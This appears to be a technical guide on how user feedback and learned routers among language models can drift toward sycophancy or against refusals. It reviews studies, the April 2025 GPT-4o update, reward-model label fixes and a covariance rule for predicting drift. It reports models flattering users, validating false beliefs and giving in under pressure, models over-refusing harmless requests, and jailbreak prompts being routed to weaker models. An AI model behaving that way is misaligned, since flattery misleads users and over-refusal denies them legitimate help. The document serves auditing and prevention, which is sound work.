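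In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) help explain the conflict by testing sycophancy both above and below a model's ordinary level. They had 200 people each discuss public policy with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an ordinary version with no special instructions, one that put accuracy before agreement, and two that were sycophantic to different degrees. People were least satisfied with the accuracy-first version, rating it 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the ordinary one. If the sycophantic versions did any better than the ordinary one, the difference was too small for a study of this size to detect.

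The ordinary version was already quite sycophantic, siding with the user 72 to 80% of the time on three benchmarks of two-answer opinion questions. When a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the ordinary version ended up correct on 60% of questions, the accuracy-first version on 82%, and the most sycophantic version on 9%. Participants never saw these tests, so they did not knowingly choose errors. Naveed and Fain did not vary tone separately, so the accuracy-first version may also have lost points for sounding colder rather than for disagreeing.

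In the study, satisfaction differed between versions, but the number of exchanges per conversation barely did. A router trained only on how long people kept talking would therefore have had little basis for choosing between them. None of these experiments involved programming or tested Cursor's signal, which is whether the user moves on to another task.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of user feedback going wrong involved the training of a single model. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

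OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's sycophancy to a combination of changes in one update. The update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, made changes to memory, and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

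OpenAI's pre-launch checks did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, but none of those required before a launch measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users. Its A/B tests rely on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test could reward the same behaviour that the new training signal had rewarded. Comparing a new router with an old one on thumbs ratings alone would have the same problem.

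The episode is only suggestive evidence about cause, because OpenAI changed several things at once, called its findings an early assessment, and published no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* gives a broader reason for caution, because it concludes that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy. It uses three sycophancy benchmarks to test three small open models, with up to 8 billion parameters, at each stage of their training. By the end of training on example answers, the models had already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they would have after preference training. Preference training then raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

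That conclusion is about how models become sycophantic, not which answers users reward. Users could prefer agreeable answers even if preference training had never made any model more agreeable.

### Why the results differ

Most of the experimental results fit a pattern in which approval rises as an assistant goes from frank to ordinarily agreeable, then levels off or falls. Ibrahim and colleagues compared a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one from which they had removed affirming language, so their comparison covered the range where approval rises. Conlon and Schwardmann started with an ordinary model and made it more agreeable. They suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of validation that users like best.

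The range matters for routers because a router can choose only among existing models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their participants' standard opening messages to 102 other models and found that their ordinary model was about average in sycophancy, while their more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than existing models. A router is therefore unlikely to include a model sycophantic enough to incur the penalty they found, but it may include one frank enough to incur the penalty that Naveed and Fain found. If so, drift is more likely to move traffic away from the frankest models than to send it all to one extremely sycophantic model, though no one has tested this on a router.

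The tasks also differ. Participants in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues brought their own personal problems, and the largest margin in Chatbot Arena was also on moral and personal claims. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants made economic decisions, some with a correct answer, and may have wanted information more than comfort. The people giving feedback differ too. Arena voters pick the answer they like, while Community Alignment annotators work on a project about diverse values and may judge more strictly. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found disagreement even among ChatGPT users. About 9% of the online discussions it examined raised serious concerns about sycophancy, while some users valued the validation as emotional support. Averaging feedback from such users can hide a group that strongly rewards agreement.

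Operators most often hope that collecting feedback later will solve the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the GPT-4o update, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and described plans to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Delay helps when events expose the error, as when the manager's boss checks her figure. It helps less with personal advice. In a three-week study of 1,364 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that participants kept rating the sycophantic assistant as more helpful than the neutral one and felt increasingly understood by it. Meanwhile, they became less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than people who used the neutral assistant (5.51 against 5.70 on a 7-point scale), which a score for satisfaction with the assistant would have missed.

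In the Claude.ai conversations, later feedback would have caught some problems but probably not others. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted, regretted it and came back to complain. But most users who acted on false beliefs that Claude had validated still held those beliefs, so waiting longer would probably have produced more approval.

### What an operator should conclude

Because the evidence varies this much by topic and audience, an operator can't rely on a published study to determine whether its own feedback rewards agreement. The table shows how to interpret each result for claims that did not deserve agreement.

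| Among answers from the same model | Between models on the same kind of query | What to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement earns approval | The more agreeable model earns more approval, and agreement explains part of its lead | The reward favours sycophancy and the pool lets the router act on it. Correct the reward on these routes before the next training run. |
| Agreement earns approval | Models agree about equally often, or other qualities outweigh agreement | The feedback is biased, but this pool gives the bias little effect. Repeat the test whenever a model joins the pool or changes version. |
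| No clear effect | The more agreeable model earns more approval | Users may like that model for its skill, speed or warmth. Traffic will still move toward it, so measure the harm on its routes whatever the reason. |
| Agreement loses approval | The more agreeable model earns less approval | The feedback discourages sycophancy on these queries. Do not assume the same for other topics. |
| No clear effect | No clear effect | Check how large an effect the sample could have missed before treating the feedback as safe. |

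If the test finds no effect, the operator still needs to calculate whether an effect too small to detect could change routing. Suppose the data cannot rule out that undeserved agreement raises approval by 6 points, and that two models differ by 20 points in how often they give it. Agreement could then give the more agreeable model a 1.2-point advantage in predicted satisfaction. If the two models' scores usually lie within a point of each other, that advantage is enough to decide which one gets the query, and the operator needs more data. If they usually lie 5 points apart, collecting more data can wait.

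If the feedback rewards agreement only when the user's claim is correct, the operator should leave the feedback unchanged. Penalising all agreement would teach the router to prefer models that argue with users who are right.

If an operator finds a problem and replaces users with an AI judge, the judge needs the same test. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write grading instructions for 20 admirable values they thought likely to cause trouble, such as empathy and supportiveness. The supportiveness instructions favoured answers that "validate" the user's views. After training on instructions that stressed the 20 values, a small model agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test queries, compared with 36.9% after training on instructions that stressed the opposite values. For 20 values picked at random, the effect went in both directions. A judge's instructions can therefore reward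 sycophancy without mentioning it, and reading them is quicker than grading thousands of answers.

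## Test whether the feedback punishes refusals

Users may click thumbs-down when a model refuses to give them the personal mobile number of Toronto's mayor, and also when it refuses to give them her office number. The first refusal is justified and the second is an over-refusal, but the clicks look the same in the logs. An auditor who only compares feedback on refusals with feedback on answers will find that people dislike refusals, but will not learn whether that dislike makes the router better or worse.

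To find out, the auditor collects refusals from the logs and labels each as justified or not, without seeing how the user reacted. The auditor then compares the feedback on each group with the feedback on answers to similar requests. Here are invented figures for a service that collects thumbs ratings:

| Request | Thumbs-up when the model answers | Thumbs-up when it refuses | Penalty for refusing |
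|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| Harmful | 65% | 35% | 30 points |

The 40-point penalty is useful because it steers the router away from models that refuse harmless requests, but the 30-point penalty steers it toward models that comply with harmful ones.

### Label refusals without the user's reaction

Searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry" finds possible refusals, but many of those replies go on to answer the question. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, started with such a search, then labelled 3,500 replies by hand and trained a classifier that sorted new replies correctly 88% of the time. He separates ethical refusals, in which the model cites law, safety or propriety, from technical refusals, in which it lacks the data or ability to answer. He puts replies that add a disclaimer but still attempt the task in separate categories.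 An auditor should keep these distinctions, because whether a technical refusal was right depends on what the model could have answered, not on whether the request was harmful.

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple prompt for labelling ethical refusals. A language model reads the request and the reply, then classifies the reply as an answer, a refusal of a harmful request or a refusal of a harmless one. It doesn't see the user's reaction, which matters because an angry reaction could lead a grader to judge the refusal wrong.

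Peng and colleagues ran the prompt only on replies that had drawn negative feedback, which is enough to find wrongly punished refusals but not to measure how often users accept a refusal. An auditor would need to run it on other replies too. The auditor would also need to add earlier turns to the prompt, which has room for only one request and one reply. If the user in Toronto follows up with "I meant her mobile", a grader needs the earlier turn to know whose number he wants. The auditor should have people check a sample of the labels, and should group contested cases separately, such as requests for help in getting around an unjust rule.

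### Compare similar requests

Raw comparisons of refusals and answers can greatly exaggerate the penalty for refusing. In *RAW*, Kireyev (2026) measured whether users sent another message after a refusal in two public collections of chatbot conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. With Koala-13b, an older open model, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Adjusting for the content of the request shrank the gap to about 3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Models refuse risky requests more often, and people who send those requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies.

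His method relies on the randomness in models' responses. Given the same request twice, a model sometimes refuses once and answers once. Comparing users' behaviour across many such near-identical requests gives the operator something close to an experiment without having to run one. Labelling the refusals costs about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations. Kireyev got precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue, and in the other six he found no clear effect. For GPT-4o, the drop was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample enriched with risky requests, so an operator can't assume that an estimate from other users applies to its own.

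Kireyev did not separate justified refusals from over-refusals, so these penalties cover both. An auditor could apply his method to each group, but it needs a model that answers some requests and refuses other similar ones. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of its risky requests, but too predictably for a precise estimate. A good model will refuse the most dangerous requests every time, which leaves no answers for comparison. Having a model answer them for the audit would cause the harm the audit is meant to prevent, so the auditor has to compare different models' replies in existing logs and allow for other differences between the models.

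Continued conversation can also be a misleading sign of approval. In one set of GPT-3.5 conversations, refusals seemed to make users more likely to write again, though the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. Of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal, 78% retried or escalated the refused request. If a router were rewarded for keeping people talking, these messages would count in the refusal's favour.

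### Evidence from votes and experiments

Voters in Chatbot Arena punish ethical refusals heavily. Pasch analysed 49,938 comparisons of single replies and found that ordinary answers won 36% of the time (many comparisons end in ties), technical refusals 16% and ethical refusals 8%. Ethical refusals won only 4% of the time against ordinary answers. After he controlled for the models involved and for features such as length, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 points.

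Pasch also roughly tests whether voters distinguish justified refusals from over-refusals. He ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags harmful content. Ethical refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on unflagged ones, so voters were slightly more forgiving when the request was plainly harmful. Even this small difference may overstate their tolerance, because the competing model probably refused flagged prompts more often too, which would have made it easier to beat. A flag also doesn't reliably show that a refusal was justified.

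There is less evidence that users punish refusals in ordinary chat. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that refusals made up about 2.5% of replies in LMSYS and under 1% in WildChat, and that the refusal rate did not meaningfully differ between types of feedback. Users mostly complained about bad answers. One likely reason for the contrast is that an Arena voter sees the refusal next to another model's reply, while a chat user sees only the refusal and may leave without commenting. Kireyev's measure would capture that departure, which a count of complaints would miss.

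Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people to imagine sending a neutral-sounding question for either a harmless or a harmful reason. For example, a question about preventing network intrusions came from either an IT specialist or a would-be hacker. Each participant then rated one of five kinds of reply. On a 7-point satisfaction scale, a flat refusal scored 3.45 points below full compliance, and a refusal with an explanation scored 2.68 below. Partial compliance, which gives general information but no usable detail, scored only 1.41 below.

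Combining the terms of Zheng and colleagues' statistical model shows that a flat refusal lowered scores by about 3.9 points when the motive was harmless and 3.0 when it was harmful. They conclude that people with harmful motives took refusals worse, but they leave out a separate term for replies that did not suit the motive. Either way, participants strongly preferred compliance, even when assigned a harmful motive. The evidence is limited because participants were playing a role and their questions did not reveal the motive to the language model.

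Partial compliance complicates the auditor's count of refusals. In this study, no partially compliant reply included a statement that anything had been withheld. If a router moved traffic from models that refuse openly to models that answer vaguely, the refusal rate would fall and satisfaction would rise, though users might get little more help. The auditor should therefore label partially compliant replies separately.

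#### Admitting ignorance

Models also decline questions because they lack the information to answer them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people 18 general-knowledge questions each, with prepared replies that were true, false or refusals. Participants saw zero, two or four refusals, depending on their group. On a 5-point satisfaction scale, true answers scored about 0.75 points higher than false ones, and false answers scored roughly 1.6 points higher than refusals. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals even though they rated the false answers less accurate than the true ones. A router trained on such ratings would favour a model that guesses over one that declines when it lacks the information to answer.

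Explaining refusals helped only when they were rare. With two refusals in 18 replies, giving a reason, such as conflicting information, raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91. With four refusals, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant. The groups' final ratings of the assistant as a whole did not differ significantly. Feedback on each reply may therefore punish refusals that hardly affect people's opinion of the service.

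These refusals concerned missing knowledge, not harm, so the study cannot show how people react when a model declines a dangerous request. That reaction could be worse, since voters in Pasch's data punished ethical refusals more than technical ones.

### How 572 labels changed a reward model

Peng and colleagues show what can happen when punished refusals enter training data. They trained a reward model, which scores replies to help train other models, on ordinary WildChat conversations instead of paid raters' choices. A language model rated how satisfied each user was with a reply based on the user's next message, much as Cursor treats a correction as a failure. Dropping the unclear cases left about 186,000 labelled replies.

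While checking a sample by hand, the researchers noticed users reacting badly to correct refusals. They ran the labelling prompt on the negative cases and corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the set. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model with and without the corrections, and tested whether each version scored the better of two replies higher.

| Test pairs | Accuracy with the correction | Accuracy without it |
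|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, where refusing is right | 90.4% | 28.5% |
| Harmless requests, where answering is right | 72.0% | 97.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Mathematics | 75.6% | 74.6% |
| Code | 65.8% | 64.8% |

On harmful requests, the uncorrected version preferred the harmful answer in more than seven pairs out of ten, compared with the five expected from guessing. Its scores on chat, mathematics and code barely changed, so an operator who checked only those would have missed the problem.

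The 572 corrected labels are a small share of the 186,000, but most of the other examples taught the model nothing about when to refuse. If refusals were as rare in this set as Liu and colleagues found in WildChat, it contained fewer than 1,900 of them, and Peng and colleagues corrected the labels on at least three in ten. Users seldom thank a model for refusing, so before the correction, almost every justified refusal with a clear reaction probably had a bad label.

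Suppose a training set contains 1,000 refusals, 600 of them justified, and users complained about all 1,000. A reward model can fit those labels perfectly by giving every refusal a low score, without considering the request. If someone relabels the 600 as good, low scores for every refusal would be wrong in those 600 cases, and the model has to learn which requests should be refused.

Refusals also often use the same few sentences, which makes the shortcut easy to learn. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) found that stock refusal statements in safety training lead language models to rely on superficial cues instead of meaning. A reward model could likewise learn to score "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" low whatever the request. This would explain why the uncorrected version did so badly on harmful requests and so well on harmless ones, although Peng and colleagues did not test this directly.

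The 62-point fall is hard to dismiss as noise, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Peng and colleagues report one score per version, with no range from repeated training runs. Accuracy on harmful requests also fell, to 68.3%, when they left out a different step, which had added about 12,000 positive labels and was not aimed at refusals. Accuracy on refusals was evidently sensitive to more than one choice about the data.

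The study trained a reward model, and nobody has repeated the experiment with a router. A reward model reads the reply, so it can learn to score a phrase lower. A router such as the one built by Ong and colleagues receives only the query before choosing a model, so it would have to learn that users are dissatisfied with a particular model's replies to a particular kind of request. It could learn this only if there were enough of those requests and another model in the pool refused them less often. The effect might not show in total traffic but could be large on the few routes where refusals cluster. But if an operator used a reward model like the uncorrected one to supply the router's quality score, the bias would enter the router's reward directly.

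### When pressure against refusals helps

Over-refusal is a defect, and users are often right to punish it. In Pasch's data, 70% of ethical refusals responded to prompts that the moderation tool had not flagged, including lighthearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games. A router that learned to avoid models that refuse such requests would serve people better. Reducing over-refusal also doesn't have to make a model unsafe. *Refuse without Refusal* reports that training models on the reasons for refusing, without the stock refusal sentence, reduced false refusals and rarely made the models less safe.

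The correction by Peng and colleagues also made the reward model 25 points less accurate on harmless requests, so that it scored a refusal above a helpful answer in 28% of the pairs for those requests. A router trained on its scores might favour models that refuse harmless requests. An operator who repairs the feedback should therefore measure both kinds of error before and after the repair.

Avoiding refusals can also mean accepting worse answers. In *User preferences for large language model refusals*, Kireyev and Vitorino (2025) modelled Arena voters' choices and found that proprietary models gave better responses but refused more often, which allowed weaker open models to compete for risky prompts. A router trained on the same votes could learn to send risky prompts to weaker models because they refuse less. A mediocre answer may well be better than none for a novelist asking how a poisoning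 would look to a detective, but a refusal is the better reply to someone planning a poisoning.

If the test shows that only over-refusals lose approval, the operator can leave the feedback on refusals uncorrected. If justified refusals lose approval too, the operator should correct the reward for those refusals only, since raising the score of every refusal would also reduce the penalty for over-refusals. The operator should also track the penalties for justified refusals and over-refusals separately over time. A combined penalty could shrink because models had stopped refusing requests for harmless jokes, even if users still penalized justified refusals as much as before.

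The main practical difficulty is that few justified refusals receive feedback. If models refuse 1% of requests and 30% of those refusals are justified, 100,000 logged replies contain about 300 justified refusals. If one user in fifty clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, only about six of those refusals have a rating. The auditor will usually have to combine several months of logs or use a more common signal, such as the user's next message.

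## Predict which models will gain traffic

Biased feedback makes a routed system more sycophantic only if the models in the pool differ in how sycophantic they are and the more sycophantic ones earn more reward. An auditor who can estimate each model's sycophancy and reward can predict which way the system will drift, and roughly how fast, before the operator turns on learning.

### The covariance rule

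Take a router that divides one kind of query among several models and adjusts their shares of the traffic in rounds. After each round it multiplies every model's share by exp(η × reward), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. The learning rate η (eta) sets how strongly the router reacts to a difference in reward. For model i, with share wᵢ and average reward rᵢ:

new wᵢ = wᵢ exp(ηrᵢ) / (w₁ exp(ηr₁) + w₂ exp(ηr₂) + …)

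If η is small, the new share is close to wᵢ × (1 + η(rᵢ − r̄)), where r̄ is the average reward over all traffic. A model therefore gains traffic if its reward is above r̄ and loses traffic if its reward is below. To get the effect on sycophancy, the auditor multiplies each model's change in share by its sycophancy rate sᵢ and adds up the results:

change in average sycophancy ≈ η × Σ wᵢ sᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) = η × Cov(s, r)

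The covariance Cov(s, r) is positive when more sycophantic models tend to earn more reward. It equals the variance of sycophancy across the pool times a slope, the extra reward that goes with each extra point of sycophancy. If either the variance or the slope is zero, the first-order drift is zero. Variance depends on squared differences, so doubling the differences in sycophancy between models makes the system drift four times as fast at the same slope.

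Suppose three models start with equal traffic, satisfaction is the only reward, and η is 10.

| Sycophancy | Satisfaction | Share at the start | Share after 1 update | Share after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.72 | 33.3% | 26.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.20 | 0.74 | 33.3% | 32.9% | 11.7% |
| 0.30 | 0.76 | 33.3% | 40.2% | 86.7% |

The covariance is 0.00133, so the rule predicts that the first update will raise average sycophancy by 0.0133; the exact increase is 0.0132. Ten updates raise the average from 0.20 to about 0.285. Ten steps as large as the first would raise it to 0.333, which is impossible because no model in the pool is that sycophantic. Drift slows because the variance shrinks as traffic concentrates on one model. If the satisfaction scores are reversed, so that the frankest model earns 0.76, ten updates lower the average to about 0.115.

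The slope can arise even if users have no taste for flattery. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) scored eight current models separately on sycophancy and on whether they properly acknowledged the user's feelings. The least sycophantic model was also the coldest. If users marked it down for coldness, a router would move traffic away from it and sycophancy would rise, even if those users did not mind being corrected.

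Skill can also affect ratings more than sycophancy does. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants talked to either GPT-5.2 or the older GPT-4o, and GPT-5.2's usefulness rating was 0.18 points higher. Making a model more sycophantic lowered its rating by 0.07 points. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that newer models please people more without being more sycophantic. A router trained on those ratings would have favoured GPT-5.2, mostly for reasons unrelated to flattery.

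#### The same condition in training

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives a similar rule for training a single model on human preferences. Training shifts probability among the model's possible answers to a prompt, much as routing shifts traffic among the models in a pool. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(β × reward), where β sets how strongly training favors high-reward answers. For small β, the sycophancy rate changes by about β times the covariance of sycophancy and reward. If the grader marks each answer only as sycophantic or not, the rate rises when answers that agree with the user earn more reward on average than answers that correct the user.

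When β is large, the averages are no longer enough to predict the direction of change, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards can reverse it. The same could happen in a router that reacts strongly to single ratings. The experiments in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* found reward gaps favouring agreement on a fair share of prompts, and these gaps predicted which way the models' behaviour moved.

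A router can't raise the rate of wrongful agreement as high as training can. Training can turn a model that wrongly agrees in 30% of its answers to a prompt into one that does so almost every time, by making those answers more probable. A router can only choose among the models as they are, so if no model in the pool wrongly agrees more than 30% of the time on a given query, the routed system won't either.

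### Routers that always take the top score

Many routers send each query to the model with the highest score rather than adjusting shares gradually. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) built a simple router of this kind for five models. They sampled 32 answers to each prompt from each model and scored them with a reward model trained on human preferences. They then fitted a linear formula to predict a model's average score from the prompt alone. The router picks the model with the highest predicted score after the usual deduction for cost.

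If such a router predicted satisfaction perfectly in the three-model example, it would immediately send every query to the most sycophantic model, and the average would jump to 0.30. It would do the same if that model led by 0.001 instead of 0.02, because the size of the lead does not affect the router's choice.

The predictions vary from query to query, so a model with a small lead does not win every time. Lai, Chen and Ye (2026) measured how often it does in *When LLM Routers Overpay*, using queries on which a cheap model and an expensive one did equally well. When they added only random noise to the models' scores, the expensive model won about half the time. Also giving the more capable models a small fixed bonus raised that to 68 to 79%, depending on the benchmark. Shuffling the bonuses among the models brought it back to about half.

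Lai and colleagues found the same pattern in routers trained in the usual ways. One regression-based router had mostly learned which model was better in general. It scored the expensive model higher on 97.6% of these ties. The figure was 98.6% when they kept only each model's average score over all queries, and just under half when they kept only the part of the score that varied with the query.

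A bonus from sycophancy would presumably work the same way. A model that flatters users a little on every topic would have slightly higher average user satisfaction, and the router would keep choosing it on queries where a franker model was just as good. This is an inference, since Lai and colleagues used benchmark scores, not user satisfaction.

#### Collapse onto one model

A model that keeps its lead across queries can draw nearly all the traffic. When Lai and colleagues raised the budget on a benchmark with 11 models, several routers ended up sending almost every query to GPT-4, the strongest and most expensive model. A perfect router that broke ties by cost would have used GPT-4 for fewer than 20% of queries. The survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) calls this concentration of traffic routing collapse.

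Routers can also learn to overuse the cheapest model. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the smallest model was the right choice for 79.3% of the training examples, and the router learned to choose it nearly always. It sent 621 queries to a model that was too small for them and only one to a model larger than necessary. Guessing the most common label was the easiest way to score well in training. Changing the training objective to count all labels equally partly fixed the problem.

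Sometimes a router adds almost nothing beyond the choice of a single model. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, trained a router to minimise harmful output and tested it on unseen categories of request. In 82 to 91% of cases it sent every request to one model, the one an operator without a router would have picked from the training data. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found four common faults in commercial routers, one of them a poor choice of model pool. It then built a router that avoided the other three and gave it a well-chosen pair of models, but this router did no better than random routing, within noise.

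Collapse makes prediction easier for an auditor. The system becomes as sycophantic as the winning model, and the mix effect stops until the pool, the reward or the budget changes. Collapse even protects users if the winning model is not very sycophantic. The auditor should therefore work out which model has the highest average reward across all traffic before studying finer differences.

### How a router can be worse than every model in its pool

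A router that does distinguish between queries poses a different risk. Suppose half of a service's queries are moral and half are factual, and its two models have opposite weaknesses.

| | Sycophancy on moral queries | Sycophancy on factual queries | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| Model B | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| Router that picks the more pleasing model | 40% | 40% | 40% |
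| Router that picks the franker model | 10% | 10% | 10% |

If users are more satisfied with whichever model flatters them more on a given topic, the router sends moral queries to A and factual ones to B. The system is then sycophantic on 40% of queries, although either model alone would be sycophantic on 25%.

An auditor who applied the covariance rule to the overall averages would miss this. Both models average 25%, so the variance is zero and the rule predicts no drift. On moral queries, though, they differ by 30 points. If satisfaction rises by 2 points for every 10 points of sycophancy, as in the three-model example, the covariance is 0.0045. With η at 10, the first update would raise sycophancy by about 4.5 points on those queries and by the same amount on factual ones. The auditor should compute the covariance separately for each kind of query and then average the results, weighted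 by traffic.

On any one query, the system can be at most as sycophantic as its most sycophantic model on that query. The average of these limits across queries is the ceiling for the whole system. Here it is 40%, and it can be well above the worst model's overall rate. An operator who already uses model A and adds B because B looks no worse overall raises the ceiling from 25% to 40%.

### How much current models differ

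Models often differ widely in how frequently they agree inappropriately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same test questions without any information about the user, and the rate ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. In a pool with gaps this wide, even a weak user preference for agreement could give one model a clear lead in satisfaction.

Failure rates still differ among newer models. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a simulated user press each model over five messages, the rate was 26.2% for Grok 4.6, 27.4% for GPT-6 Astra and 64.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Failures are probably rarer on ordinary traffic, because the researchers wrote two versions of each scenario and, where they could, kept one that another model had failed. They also used Gemini 3.8 Flash to draft the scenarios, which may have affected its result.

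The gaps depend on what information the service gives the model about the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues added a short profile of the user, inappropriate agreement rose by 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus and by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Adding a profile could therefore separate two models with similar scores by about 20 points. An auditor should measure the models with the same memory and instructions that the service gives them.

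#### Whether models swap places

The two-model example works only if the models' ranking changes with the query. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) in effect tested for this by having a simulated user insist on either a false fact or a stereotype for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model gave in.

| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
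|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

The models rank in the same order in every column, which is evidence against frequent reversals. But the gaps between them vary widely. After five turns, DeepSeek and Claude were 8 points apart on false facts and 21 points apart on stereotypes. A few of the false-fact cases reflect ignorance, because the model was wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 judged all the answers, including its own.

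Pressure from the user can reverse how models rank. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear* (2026) scored advice on dementia care against seven quality criteria, using five prompts with different amounts of social pressure. At the lowest level, Mistral Large met 6.0 criteria on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 met 5.2. Under the strongest pressure, Mistral fell to 0.2 and Claude to 3.2. The study is small, but it suggests that an auditor should sort queries by how insistent the user is as well as by topic.

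#### Reasoning effort and model generation

More reasoning does not seem to make models much less sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann ran GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 at their lowest and highest reasoning settings. The share of arguments that supported the user's leaning changed by only a few percentage points, in no consistent direction. Tang and colleagues compared two versions of the small open model Olmo 3, one trained to reason at length and one not. The reasoning version gave in about as often on false facts (88% versus 90%) and more often on stereotypes (62% versus 44%).

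Their transcripts suggest an explanation. Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave in and its reasoning was readable, and in 50 to 89% of them the reasoning still contained the correct position. More reasoning would not help in those cases, because the model already had the right answer. A router that only chooses between quick and reasoned answers, as ChatGPT's first one did, may therefore have little effect on sycophancy unless the two models were also trained differently.

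Newer models are not reliably less sycophantic. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) reports average sycophancy scores of 1.43, 1.83 and 1.48 for three generations of Google's Gemini models. The rise in the middle generation came mostly from certain topics and model versions, so an operator who replaces one version with another should measure the new version's sycophancy on each kind of query.

#### Refusals

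The covariance rule also works for refusals, with each model's refusal rate in place of its sycophancy. If models that refuse more earn less reward, the covariance is negative and the system refuses less over time. The auditor should again separate justified refusals from over-refusals.

One model may have high rates of both justified refusals and over-refusals. Among the 44 models in Bhatti and Vaddina's pool, the one that produced the least harmful output refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. If users penalised it for over-refusals, a router would send it less traffic, and fewer harmful requests would reach this cautious model. Correcting the reward for justified refusals would only partly prevent this if over-refusals were much more common than justified ones. That result concerns one model on one set of benchmarks, so an operator should check whether the two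 rates are correlated in its own pool.

### Whether cheap models please users more

When the reward is satisfaction minus λ × cost, the covariance splits into two parts:

Cov(s, reward) = Cov(s, satisfaction) − λ × Cov(s, cost)

Cost pressure therefore adds to sycophancy only if the cheaper models are more sycophantic. In the three-model example, suppose the frankest model costs 3 cents per answer, the middle one 2 and the most sycophantic one 1. With λ at 0.01 per cent of cost, the covariance rises from 0.00133 to 0.002, and the first update increases sycophancy by 50% more than it would without cost pressure. If the prices are reversed, the covariance falls to 0.00067. With the reversed prices and λ at 0.02, all three models would have a reward of 0.70 and traffic would not change, while a higher λ would make the system franker.

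The evidence shows no general link between price and sycophancy. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's cheaper line, did worst in the test by Pulipaka and colleagues, but Grok 4.6 did best, and Cursor's router uses a Grok model as its cheap option. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* cites earlier studies in which sycophancy rose with model size, which would make the expensive models more sycophantic. An operator has to calculate the covariance between sycophancy and cost for its own pool of models, and recalculate it when prices change.

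Refusal rates are not simply linked to price either. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested whether five models recommend software packages that do not exist. GPT-5.4-mini, a small model, refused 31.51% of the prompts, so sending it more of this work would raise the refusal rate. Other cheap models may be easier to misuse. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* reports that, in one benchmark, routers that sort queries by category can send jailbreak attempts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards) to weaker and less safe models.

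Because routers tend to collapse onto a single model, an operator can roughly forecast the system's sycophancy rate from the rates of two models. On a tight budget, the system's rate may approach that of the cheapest model, and on a loose budget, that of the model with the highest average satisfaction. If these two rates differ by 20 points, a change in budget could move the system's rate by nearly as much, even if what users reward stays the same.

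Attempts to stop overspending can also shift traffic. Lai and colleagues propose a router that chooses the cheaper model whenever two are about equally good. It saved money and kept quality competitive on benchmarks. But if an operator defined "equally good" by user satisfaction, a frank answer and a flattering one could tie, and the router would choose the cheaper model even if it gave the flattering answer. On routes where the cheaper model is more sycophantic, the router would also need to compare correctness before breaking a tie on price.

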